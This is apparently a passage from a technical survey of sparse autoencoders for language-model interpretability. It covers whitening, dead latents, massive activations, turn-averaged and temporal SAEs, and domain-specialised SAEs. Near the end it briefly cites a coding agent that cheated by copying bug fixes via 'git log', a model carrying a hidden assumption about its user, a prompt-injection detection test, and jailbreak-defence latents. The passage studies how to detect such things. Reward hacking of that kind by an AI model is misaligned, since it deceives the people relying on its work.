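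Under superposition, a rare feature may lie along a direction that common features also use. Whitening then divides all of them by the same number, so the ratio stays at 16,000. Whitening can therefore help a rare feature only to the extent that common features don't use its direction.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with and without whitening. The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents. Besides explained variance, they reported three interpretability scores from a benchmark called SAEBench:

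- Sparse probing measures how accurately a single latent can classify texts by some known property, such as their language.
- Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting latents removes an unwanted association from a classifier, such as that between gender and profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one class damages only the classifier for that class.

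| Average score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

For ReLU SAEs, the sparse probing score rose by 7.15% and explained variance fell by 5.02%. The other two scores, which are meant to measure how well an SAE disentangles concepts, rose by 54% and 372%. For TopK SAEs, the probing score rose by a similar amount, but neither disentanglement score changed significantly.

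The improvement in probing is probably real. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the SAEBench tests on an unchanged SAE with different random seeds, and estimated that a difference between two single runs of the probing test means little unless it is at least 0.035. The gain from whitening was about 0.054, averaged over many SAEs. The two disentanglement scores are much more doubtful. At some settings, both got worse as SAEs received more training, and Chanin recommends against using either to evaluate SAEs.

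None of these metrics measures rare features directly. Probing uses properties that researchers chose in advance and have many labelled examples of, so an SAE could score higher without finding any more rare features. Chanin also uses a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features of steadily declining frequency, which would suit a test of whether whitening recovers more of the rare ones.

This experiment is also hard to treat as a test of the variance explanation because Sarawatula and Klindt apply the sparsity penalty to whitened activations but convert the rebuilt activations back to their original scale before measuring the reconstruction loss. A low-variance direction therefore counts for as little in that loss as it would without whitening. They attribute the gains to an easier training problem, in which the sparsest solution lies closer to the true features. They illustrate this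 with a two-dimensional simulation, which is much simpler than a language model.

An SAE could instead measure its error on the whitened scale, so that a direction with a thousandth of another's variance counts equally. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, object that high-variance directions may hold more of the structure worth decomposing. Whitening also amplifies any low-variance directions that contain only noise, and Sarawatula and Klindt worry that in their own method the SAE may use part of its capacity to describe that noise.

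They suggest replacing the reconstruction loss with the language model's prediction error when it runs on the rebuilt activations. That would reward use much more directly. But the loss would still be an average over tokens, so a feature that matters on one token in 100,000 would have little influence on training unless its effect there was enormous.

### How uneven activations kill latents

The distribution of the activations can also stop latents from firing at all. Using identical settings, Simon and colleagues found that almost no latents were dead in an SAE for GPT-2, but 72% were dead in one for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced most of the difference to activations whose mean is far from zero.

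Before any training, a latent with encoder weights w receives the input

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the content. Suppose one dimension of the activation is always close to 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that dimension gets a constant +10 and fires on every token, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

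The severity of the problem depends on γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, the length of the mean relative to the typical variation around it. Under the assumption that the varying part is roughly Gaussian, the share of latents whose input stays negative throughout a sample of 100,000 tokens is

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero when γ is 1, about 20% when γ is 5, and approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK SAEs lose even more, because the few latents best aligned with the mean take all k places on every token. With 64 places and 8,192 latents, the share of dead latents can approach 99.2%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well, with correlations of 0.82 for latents that never received a positive input and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k.

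Training repairs this only slowly. A dead latent receives no training signal of its own, so a latent with a permanently negative input can revive only as the SAE's offset b moves towards the mean. In simulations with γ at 30 or more, b had moved only 50–70% of the way there after two million steps. The remedy is mean-centring. Before training, Simon and colleagues set b to the geometric median of the activations, because a few extreme tokens can pull the ordinary mean away from the typical token. On ESM3, a protein model, this cut initial dead latents from 83% to nearly none. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents then captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

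Centring doesn't help when the variance is concentrated in very few directions. In Evo1, a model of DNA, 4 of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance. Even after centring, 73% of latents were dead at the start of training, because only latents aligned with those few components ever ranked in the top k. Whitening reduced the share of latents dead at the start to zero in this layer and in every other affected layer.

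The results are better for language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead latents on every language model in their suite, including GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT. But their dictionaries were small, and dead latents become more common as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions, but only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents after they initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added their auxiliary loss.

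The layer and component also matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports more dead latents where activations used fewer effective dimensions, which was in the outputs of every attention layer and of the last two feedforward layers. To address this, the paper initialises all latents within the directions of highest variance. This revives latents without changing the data or the loss, but it does not help with features outside those directions.

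Dead latents can't be the main reason that SAEs for language models miss rare features, though, because the smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had hardly any dead latents and still missed the rarer concepts.

### One direction that dwarfs the others

Variance in language models can be extremely uneven. A few tokens produce enormous values in a few dimensions. These values are called massive activations, and models use them to direct attention to particular tokens largely regardless of content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. The two dominant dimensions in GPT-2 are probably an example of this.

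A direction of this size can hide poor reconstruction of everything else. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest

An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside one large direction unexplained. The large direction also took up active latents. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, including Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents pointed at least partly along it.

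Delisle and Tan propose a "bypass", which removes this direction before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. They compared it with whitening at the same total number of active coefficients, and measured how much variance outside the dominant direction remained unexplained:

| Model | Standard | Bypass | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 22.1% | 21.9% | 21.8% |
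| Gemma 2 2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% |

The result for Qwen is good evidence that squared error can favour reconstructions that are less useful to the language model. Whitening raised total error to 2.4 times the standard SAE's, yet the language model predicted text better with the whitened SAE's reconstructions (a loss of 2.465, down from 2.505). In the other three models, though, neither method changed the error outside the dominant direction by more than about 2%, and whitening made GPT-2's predictions slightly worse.

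Even in Qwen, the gain probably has little to do with treating all directions equally. To keep whitening stable, Delisle and Tan add a constant equal to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance to every variance before dividing. One direction holds 99.9% of Qwen's variance, so the average variance in the others is hundreds of times smaller than this constant, and most of them stay in roughly their original proportions to one another. Whitening then mainly shrinks the dominant direction, which would explain why it performs so much like the bypass.

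Several public collections of SAEs largely avoid the problem. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% higher than the overall unexplained share. The bypass also made little difference to what latents could detect. On four text-classification tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

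Massive activations also distort rankings based on use rather than variance, which are made by deleting each latent in turn and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. TopK training allows several latents to rebuild the dominant direction jointly while their other components cancel out. Deleting one of these latents upsets the cancellation and makes predictions much worse, even if the latent represents nothing in particular. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents that pointed even slightly along the dominant direction, between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred across runs in the affected models.

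Even a corrected ranking covers only the latents that training has produced. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, researchers usually use the same variance-based tools to choose what to intervene on, so an intervention can confirm that a known feature matters without revealing features those tools missed.

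## The view that sparse token-level features favour words over behaviour

Another explanation is that an ordinary SAE rebuilds each token's activation separately, using only a few latents. This works well for something that one direction can represent on one token, such as the word "therefore", but less well for a diffuse behaviour such as careful reasoning, whose evidence may be spread over many directions and tokens. Adding latents or rescaling the activations would not fix this.

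### Why a sparse code keeps the cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical version of the argument. They treat the activation on a piece of reasoning as the sum of two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a stable lexical cue, such as the word "wait", which models often write when they reason step by step. The cue's strength is a. The vector g represents whatever varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, perpendicular to v₁ and to each other. (Here k counts directions, not active latents as in TopK.) The average squared length of g is 1, so that of bg is b².

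Suppose that the dictionary has exactly one latent for each of these directions. Without a sparsity penalty, it could rebuild h perfectly. With an L1 penalty of weight λ (the sum-of-strengths penalty described earlier), the best code shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than λ/2 to zero. A strong cue survives with strength a − λ/2. The spread part consists of many components with a typical size of b/√(k−1), and if there are enough of them, nearly all fall below the cut-off. The squared size that remains is on average at most

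b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k−1)/(2b)

Here u is the cut-off divided by the typical size of a component. If λ/b is 0.4 and there are 100 directions, u is 2 and at most about 5.4% of the spread part's squared size survives. With 400 directions, u is 4 and less than 0.01% survives. In both cases, a cue as large as the whole spread part (a = b) keeps 80% of its strength.

The model is idealised, since real dictionaries are learned and their directions overlap. The Gaussian assumption matters more, because it makes the spread part point in a new random direction each time. If a language model also had one fixed direction for reasoning itself, that direction would be as stable as the cue and would also survive the penalty. The theorem therefore explains why a sparse code would lose the variation within a behaviour, but it doesn't show whether models represent behaviours in this spread-out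 way. Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

The result also depends on the type of SAE. For TopK, the bound falls only in proportion to K log k / k, where K is the number of active latents. With 64 active latents and 400 directions, the bound is above 100%, so it sets no useful limit. The 64 largest of 400 Gaussian components hold about 58% of the squared size, but keeping them would take every active latent, leaving none for the rest of the token's content. The Gemma 3 SAEs in the experiments used a different penalty, L0, which adds a fixed amount for each active latent whatever its strength. Very small components would not be worth that penalty either, but the 5.4% figure does not apply.

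The activations may also lead SAEs to learn features for words rather than behaviour. According to the forum post *tokenized saes infusing per token biases*, activations in GPT-2 Small can often be approximated closely from the last three tokens alone. An SAE can therefore reach a low reconstruction loss by recognising short sequences of tokens. These approximations are close only in squared error, and GPT-2 predicts text much less accurately when they replace its activations.

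### Latents that appear to detect reasoning

To find latents for reasoning, researchers often look for those that fire more strongly on reasoning text than on other text. Ma and colleagues found latents this way, then tried to show that they were responding to something other than reasoning. They used six open models in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, dataset or ranking method. The reasoning text came from two collections of worked answers, one to hard mathematics problems and one to general questions. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They split all the text into 64-token passages.

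For each latent, they recorded its strongest activation in each passage. They calculated Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages for reasoning and other text divided by the standard deviation, and kept the 100 latents with the highest values as candidates. The candidates' mean d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations, so these latents did distinguish reasoning from other text.

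The researchers then tested the candidates by token injection. They found the words and short phrases on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into passages that contained no reasoning, typically three tokens at the start. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified each candidate by the most effective one. In the main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fired more strongly after the insertion.

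That range includes effects as small as d = 0.2. It falls to 23% to 66% when only large effects (d of at least 0.8) are counted. Gemma 2 models were less sensitive. In two of the four runs on them, only 43% of candidates responded at all, and no more than 8% responded strongly in any run. But even moderate sensitivity can matter. Among the main configurations, a layer of Gemma 3 12B had the fewest responsive candidates, yet injection raised the average activation there from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning.

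Some candidates did not respond to injection. The researchers tested up to 20 of these per configuration, using Gemini 3 Pro to guess what pattern each latent responded to, write passages with that pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrase the reasoning on which the latent had fired most. A passage without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. All 248 latents tested in the main configurations failed. One latent in Gemma 3 4B fired on step-by-step arithmetic, but also on instructions for packing china that contained the words "separately" and "individually". It did not fire on a reworded version of one of the calculations.

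The injection results are more convincing than those of the other test. That test is very demanding, because Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts at each kind of counterexample per round. It would help to know how many latents for uncontroversial concepts could pass it. Some paraphrases also removed the reasoning, not just its wording. One turned a first-person account of deciding what to say about trends in AI into a plain statement about generative AI, and a latent for reasoning arguably should not fire on that.

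In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for one reasoning dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. This small overlap is another reason to doubt that the candidates represent reasoning in general.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single latents. Information about reasoning could be spread across many latents, or one latent could respond to both a cue and some aspect of the reasoning. A classifier that uses many latents at once might still detect this information. But someone reading through a list of latents to see what a model does would mostly find latents that respond to phrases such as "Let's break down".

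### What pooling and labelling add

Some of this preference for words may come from pooling, a step after SAE training in which researchers reduce a latent's activations across a text to one number so that they can compare whole texts. Suppose that in a 200-token answer, one latent fires with strength 10 on a single word and another fires with strength 1 on every token. Taking the maximum ranks the single-word latent first, by 10 to 1, while taking the sum ranks the other first, by 200 to 10. The average gives the same order as the sum.

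Ma and colleagues used the maximum activation because it depends less on the length of the text and on how often a cue is repeated. However, it also favours latents with sharp peaks, which are probably the most tied to particular words, so their results may overstate how much SAEs in general depend on words. They got similar results with two other ranking methods, but both also started from the maximum activation.

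Labelling can have a similar effect because it relies on the texts where a latent fires most strongly. If a latent fires weakly throughout polite answers and strongly on the word "please", the strongest examples will all contain "please", and the label will probably mention only that word.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained SAEs whose latents can stay active for different lengths of time. They had a language model label the latents from their strongest examples, then scored each label by how well it predicted the latent's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, labels for the slowest 1% of latents scored 0.79 and those for the fastest half scored 0.89. In Pythia-160M, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93. The slower latents were also more likely to start firing on punctuation and conjunctions, where the token reveals little about the topic. The labels for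 slow latents were still fairly good, so labelling is probably a smaller problem than the choice of latents. But labelling may be one reason an SAE pipeline for model diffing can report a rise in tables as a rise in pipe characters.

### Averaging over a whole turn

If rebuilding tokens one at a time causes the problem, one solution is to rebuild something larger. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average a model's activations over a turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. They then train an otherwise ordinary SAE on the averages:

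x̄ = (1/n) Σ xₜ

L = ‖x̄ − SAE(x̄)‖²

Here n is the number of tokens in the turn and xₜ is the activation on token t.

The average acts as a low-pass filter, which reduces what changes quickly from token to token and keeps what changes slowly. Suppose a behaviour adds a component of squared size 1 to every activation in a turn, while the details of individual words add a squared size of 100. On a single token, the behaviour makes up about 1% of the total. The turns in this study averaged about 168 tokens. If the word details are independent from token to token, averaging over 168 tokens reduces their squared size to about 0.6, while the behaviour's stays at 1, which is about 63% of the new total. Activations on nearby tokens are correlated, so the real gain would be smaller.

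Der and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B and about 1.6 million assistant turns from real chatbot conversations. They compared the turn-averaged SAE with a token-level SAE of the same size, 32,768 latents. They also built a nested SAE, in which half of the latents have to rebuild the turn's average by themselves while the whole dictionary rebuilds each token:

L = Σ ‖xₜ − SAE(xₜ)‖² + ‖x̄ − SAE_inner(x̄)‖²

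The nested SAE reconstructed tokens almost as well as the token-level SAE, with a normalised error of 0.167 compared with 0.162. Training on averages seems necessary, since the token-level SAE reconstructed averages poorly, with an error of 0.355 compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE.

In one example, an assistant answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The active latents in the token-level SAE concerned digits and numerical reasoning, but none indicated a mistake. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents labelled as incorrect answers to digit puzzles and as confidently stated numerical errors. The nested SAE also had a latent for incorrect answers to puzzles.

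The researchers chose this example by hand because the contrast was clear. The latents also may not detect errors. If chatbots nearly always get such puzzles wrong, a latent that responds to the puzzle itself would have only wrong answers among its strongest examples, and would get the same label. Checking whether it also fires on correct answers would show whether it detects the error or the puzzle.

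For a broader test, they took 2,000 new turns and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe each one under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and intent. A judge, also Sonnet 4.6, then compared two lists of latent descriptions and chose the one that covered the turn more completely. In a separate test, the judge was given one list and picked the matching text out of ten.

| Latents | Pooling | Coverage comparisons won | Right text identified |
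|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | none needed | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Token-level | maximum | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Token-level | sum | 60.2% | 87.0% |
| Nested | sum | 31.5% | 70.6% |
| Nested | maximum | 3.4% | 57.3% |

Turn-averaged latents give a fuller description of a turn, but token-level latents are better at distinguishing it from others. This makes sense because an unusual word identifies a text better than its general tone does. It is less clear whether maximum pooling or summing gives the token-level SAE better coverage. Maximum pooling did slightly better in these comparisons, but slightly worse when the judge ranked all five lists together.

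The coverage result is probably right in direction, but its size is uncertain. When the researchers supplied the opening words of Sonnet's verdict, a common way to control the format, the turn-averaged SAE won only 49.1% of comparisons. They treat that set-up as unreliable, and the turn-averaged SAE won between 62.7% and 83.1% in the check's other three set-ups. It also scored highest on a measure that used text embeddings instead of a judge, but only narrowly, with 0.663 against 0.658 for the nested SAE.

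Labelling may also explain part of the gap. Der and colleagues labelled the turn-averaged latents from whole turns, but the others from examples with individual tokens marked. About 99% of the top latents in the nested SAE's summed lists came from the half trained on averages, yet its coverage was poor. That half has fewer latents, but labelling its latents from marked tokens may also have hidden some of what it had learned.

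Token-level SAEs do contain some latents for broad behaviours. Der and colleagues prompted Qwen to show or avoid certain traits, and looked for latents that fired more on one set of answers than on the other. For malicious answers, both the token-level and turn-averaged SAEs had latents about harmful characters. For conciseness, both had latents for compressed statements or summaries. The results for hallucination were less convincing, because the highest-ranked turn-averaged latent was for *declining* to make uncertain predictions. But this procedure starts with a named trait, so it doesn't show that anyone would notice these latents in an open-ended search.

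Averaging weakens the signal of behaviours confined to a few tokens. If a behaviour is present on 5 of 500 tokens, its strength in the average falls to 1% and its squared size to 0.01%, while a property present throughout the turn keeps its full strength. If an agent cheats by running a single "git log" command during a long turn, the signal of that cheating could easily disappear. Averaging also doesn't help with behaviours that occur in few turns. Each turn gives only one training example, so a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 100,000 turns would appear about 16 times in the data that Der and colleagues used.

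### Latents that persist across tokens

A less drastic option is to keep working at the token level but encourage some latents to stay active from one token to the next. In *Priors in time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) point out that standard SAEs implicitly treat the concepts on different tokens as independent, although language model activations have rich structure over time.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assign 20% of the latents to a high-level group. These latents have to rebuild as much of each activation as they can, and the other 80% help with what remains. An extra term in the loss rewards the high-level group for behaving similarly on neighbouring tokens. If z is the list of its activations and s is cosine similarity, the main part of the term for passage i is

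−log [ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ⁽ⁱ⁾, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ]

This term is small when the latents' activations on a token resemble those on the previous token of the same passage more than those on tokens from other passages. Without the comparison with other passages, the latents could keep the term small by never changing. Replacing the term with a simple penalty on change made classifiers using the latents 7 percentage points less accurate at identifying a passage's subject.

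Temporal SAEs recovered subject matter better than standard ones on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with little loss of grammatical information or reconstruction quality. However, when one variant on Pythia compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one, accuracy at identifying which question a token came from rose by 11 points, while accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10.

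Bhalla and colleagues also searched for differences between the answers that human raters had chosen and rejected in a dataset for training harmless assistants. A standard SAE highlighted latents for subjects such as bicycle parts. The Temporal SAE highlighted the expected latents for violence and crime, but also ones for formal language, quotations and transition words. The researchers found that rejected answers tended to be longer, because raters preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a harmful one. The Temporal SAE did help them discover a diffuse difference, but none of the latents they list was for length, so they had to work out themselves what the formal language and quotations had in common.

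Der and colleagues argue that averaging suits broad concepts better than rewarding similarity between neighbouring tokens, as a Temporal SAE does. Latents for these concepts often fire at scattered points in a text, and an average does not depend on where in the turn they fire. However, their tests did not include a Temporal SAE, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

Luo and colleagues let each latent learn how long to persist. If aₜ is what the encoder detects on the current token, the latent's state is

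hₜ = r hₜ₋₁ + (1 − r) aₜ

The SAE learns a separate r for each latent, and the decoder uses h instead of a. When r is 0, the latent depends only on the current token. When r is 0.99, its state takes about 69 tokens to halve. Most latents were fast, and a few were slow. A classifier using the slowest latents could identify the current subject of a text almost as well as one using latents chosen using subject labels.

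Luo and colleagues also examined Temporal SAEs. In Gemma 2 2B, they found, as Bhalla and colleagues had, that the high-level group changed more smoothly than the other latents. But when they trained a Temporal SAE on Pythia-160M, the high-level group changed less smoothly than the others. The extra term may therefore not always produce the intended division.

A test on prompt injection shows why it helps to have both fast and slow latents. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Luo and colleagues ran transcripts of such attacks through Gemma 2 2B and trained classifiers to recognise an injection at the end of the untrusted text. They used only failed attacks, so that the classifiers could not detect an injection from the agent's later actions. Fast latents and standard SAEs worked best at that point, but their accuracy fell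 towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while slow latents kept more of the signal.

### How much context a latent uses

A search for behaviours would be easier if researchers could tell in advance which latents respond to more than a word or two. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, propose a measure that needs no labels or language-model judge. For each earlier token t, they calculate how much a small change to its input vector xₜ would alter the latent's activation z. They convert these influences into shares that sum to 1, and take the entropy:

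pₜ = ‖∂z/∂xₜ‖² / Σₛ ‖∂z/∂xₛ‖²

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

H is 0 if only one token matters and 5 bits if 32 tokens matter equally. The researchers usually averaged H over a latent's 32 strongest activations, with 128 tokens of context for each. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name "Robert" scored near 0, one for words that introduce relative clauses scored 3.2 bits, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0.

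Lin and colleagues compared this measure with tests designed by Ma and colleagues, using a version of Llama 8B trained to reason. Latents with higher scores were less sensitive to injected tokens, with correlations between −0.39 and −0.46. When one latent was strongly sensitive to tokens and another was not, the score could be used to tell them apart correctly 73% to 84% of the time. The correlation with resistance to paraphrasing was weaker, at 0.27.

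This measure is good enough to decide which latents to examine first, but not to classify them individually. In the four SAEs tested, the average scores of the two groups differed by only 0.3 to 0.5 bits. The amount of context a latent uses also doesn't show how abstract it is, since a latent that tracked the length of an answer might depend on hundreds of tokens, while one for a subtle idea might depend on a single word. Because the measure uses a latent's strongest activations, it may miss the latent's weaker but broader role, much as labelling does.

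The measure can still correct a mistaken interpretation. Lin and colleagues applied it to 25 latents that an earlier method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. That method chose latents whose activity on a harmful request changed when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak. Twenty-one of them scored exactly zero because they fired almost only on the first token of the unwrapped prompt. Adjusting the model's activations along those 21 directions raised the model's success rate against a new type of attack from 51.1% to 91.1%, although the latents were detecting the start of the text, not harmful intent. The other four responded to the content of the request, but using them gave a success rate of only 50.4%.

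## The view that training must be directed at rare material

Bigger dictionaries, whitening and turn-averaging don't change which text the SAE trains on. Another explanation of the skew is that this text contains too few examples of rare features. On this view, the SAE can learn those features without billions of latents if researchers change the training text or how much each example counts.

Training an SAE on text where a rare concept is more common might reduce the number of latents needed to capture it. If the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet holds, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion alive latents. If that concept occurs only in physics text, and physics makes up one token in a thousand, then the concept occurs once in every million physics tokens, and an SAE trained only on physics might need about a million latents. The reduction depends on how concentrated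 the concept is, and selecting text by subject doesn't help if the concept is equally common in every subject.

### Retrieving text that resembles a seed

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) gave the first full statement of this view. At the time, researchers usually trained SAEs on the same general text as the model. Muhamed, Diab and Smith start with a seed, which is a small sample of text from the subject of interest. They use a retrieval system to find similar text in the model's pretraining corpus, then fine-tune an existing general SAE on that text without changing the number of latents. They call the result a specialised SAE.

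For physics, the researchers used a seed of 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a large collection of web pages. The general SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on activations from a middle layer of the original Gemma 2B. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the same SAE on the whole web collection.

They compared several ways of finding similar text. BM25 matches words, giving more weight to unusual ones. Dense retrieval compares embeddings, so it can match passages that share a meaning but few words. A further step, TracIn, reranks the retrieved passages using the gradient of the SAE's loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the SAE's weights change. For a passage z and the seed z′, the score is

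TracIn(z, z′) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

A high score means that a training step on z would also reduce the loss on the seed.

The main test was how well Gemma predicted physics text when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions. Every retrieval method beat the control on text from physics papers. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and reranking improved the results slightly more. BM25 did much worse when the test text was physics instructions instead of papers. Training on the seed several times had a similar drawback, probably because the SAE learned the format of the papers as well as their content.

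The researchers also looked at rare words, because better average prediction doesn't show that an SAE has learned rare features. They used Gemma's output matrix to find the ten tokens that each latent's direction most promotes. They then grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and counted how many in each group appeared in at least one latent's top ten. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the control did, and many of these were physics terms. The comparison is fair because both SAEs had the same number of latents and about 100 active per token. But it measures coverage of words rather than behaviours, and a latent that promotes a word may not fire on the corresponding concept.

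The best-known result comes from a test on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender. To correct this, they deleted the latents most responsible for the gender information, then measured accuracy separately for male and female professors and nurses. The specialised SAEs for this test started from a seed of five biographies.

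| Accuracy in the worst of the four groups | General SAEs | Specialised SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting latents | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| After deleting latents and retraining the classifier | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| With an eighth of the latents, after deletion | 48.6% | 78.8% |

Without any deletion, the worst group's accuracy was 24.4%. Specialisation added 12.5 percentage points, but almost all of this advantage disappeared once the researchers retrained the classifier. Gender is a poor example of a rare feature because the general SAEs already had many latents for gendered names and pronouns. The researchers also used labelled data to choose which latents to delete.

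The last row is better evidence for their view. They kept only 4,096 of the general SAEs' 32,768 latents to imitate a dictionary with missing features. Fine-tuning these small SAEs on the retrieved text made them slightly more useful than the full-sized general ones. Better training text can therefore make up for a smaller dictionary, at least for a subject chosen in advance.

### Training on what a general SAE misses

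Fine-tuning can also make an SAE worse at everything else. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the general SAE unchanged and training a second one on its errors. If x̂ is the general SAE's reconstruction of an activation x, the second SAE receives x and produces ê, an estimate of the error. Apart from a sparsity term, its loss is

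L = ‖(x − x̂) − ê‖²

The combined reconstruction is x̂ + ê. The second SAE's decoder has no constant offset, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fire. The researchers call the method SAE Boost.

They trained second SAEs for chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates, using a billion tokens for each. Each had only 1,024 latents, with about five active per token in training, compared with 50 in the general SAE. They also tried adding 1,024 latents to the general SAE and training only those, and fine-tuning the whole SAE. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of variance explained was as follows:

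| Method | General text | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General SAE alone | 0.719 | 0.571 | 0.455 | 0.693 |
| SAE Boost | 0.717–0.719 | 0.716 | 0.725 | 0.774 |
| Extra latents in the same SAE | 0.708–0.716 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.448–0.517 | 0.837 | 0.829 | 0.850 |

SAE Boost clearly solves forgetting, but its advantage over simply adding latents is much smaller. The added latents explained as much variance as SAE Boost, or slightly more, in all three domains, although more latents were active per token (71 on Russian text, compared with 62 for SAE Boost). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having new latents and relevant text rather than from training on the error.

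None of these figures separates rare features from common ones. The second SAE still minimises an average squared error, so within chemistry it should learn the most common missing features first. The largest gains were also in languages that were probably scarce in the general SAE's training data, a collection of educational web pages. On Japanese, explained variance rose from 0.348 to 0.695. This is good evidence that the method can fill a large gap in coverage, but little evidence about whether it finds an unusual feature within a subject that the general SAE already covers well.

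The amount of text required may be a problem too. Second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%. There may not be 100 million tokens of text that show a truly rare behaviour.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tests domain training by examining SAEs' reconstruction error. Its SAEs for Gemma 2 9B were trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, their error was smaller than that of Gemma Scope's general SAEs, and a linear function of the activation could predict less of it. Linearly predictable error may contain ordinary features that a dictionary could have represented, so the lower predictability suggests the clinical SAEs captured more of them. But this result is also an average over the domain, and doesn't show how rare those features were.

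### What choosing a seed presupposes

The main objection to these methods is that whoever chooses the seed or domain must already suspect where the behaviour lies. Muhamed and colleagues call their method unsupervised, which is accurate once the seed is chosen, because nobody specifies which latents the SAE learns. But the search covers only subjects that someone thought worth searching. The researchers acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed could cause the SAE to miss relevant concepts, and suggest finding ways to choose seeds automatically.

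This problem is more serious when the suspicion has to be more precise. A researcher could have found the agents that copied bug fixes using "git log" by choosing transcripts of coding agents as the domain, without suspecting them of cheating. It is much harder to think of a domain that would expose the Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. A seed about gender might work, but only someone who already suspected the assumption would be likely to choose it. Retrieval from a pretraining corpus may also miss a habit that a chatbot acquired later, because the corpus may contain no examples of it.

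A precise seed also removes much of the reason for using an SAE. Someone with several examples of a suspected behaviour can train a classifier, which will probably detect it better, as Peng and colleagues argue. Specialised SAEs seem most useful when someone can name a domain but not the behaviours within it.

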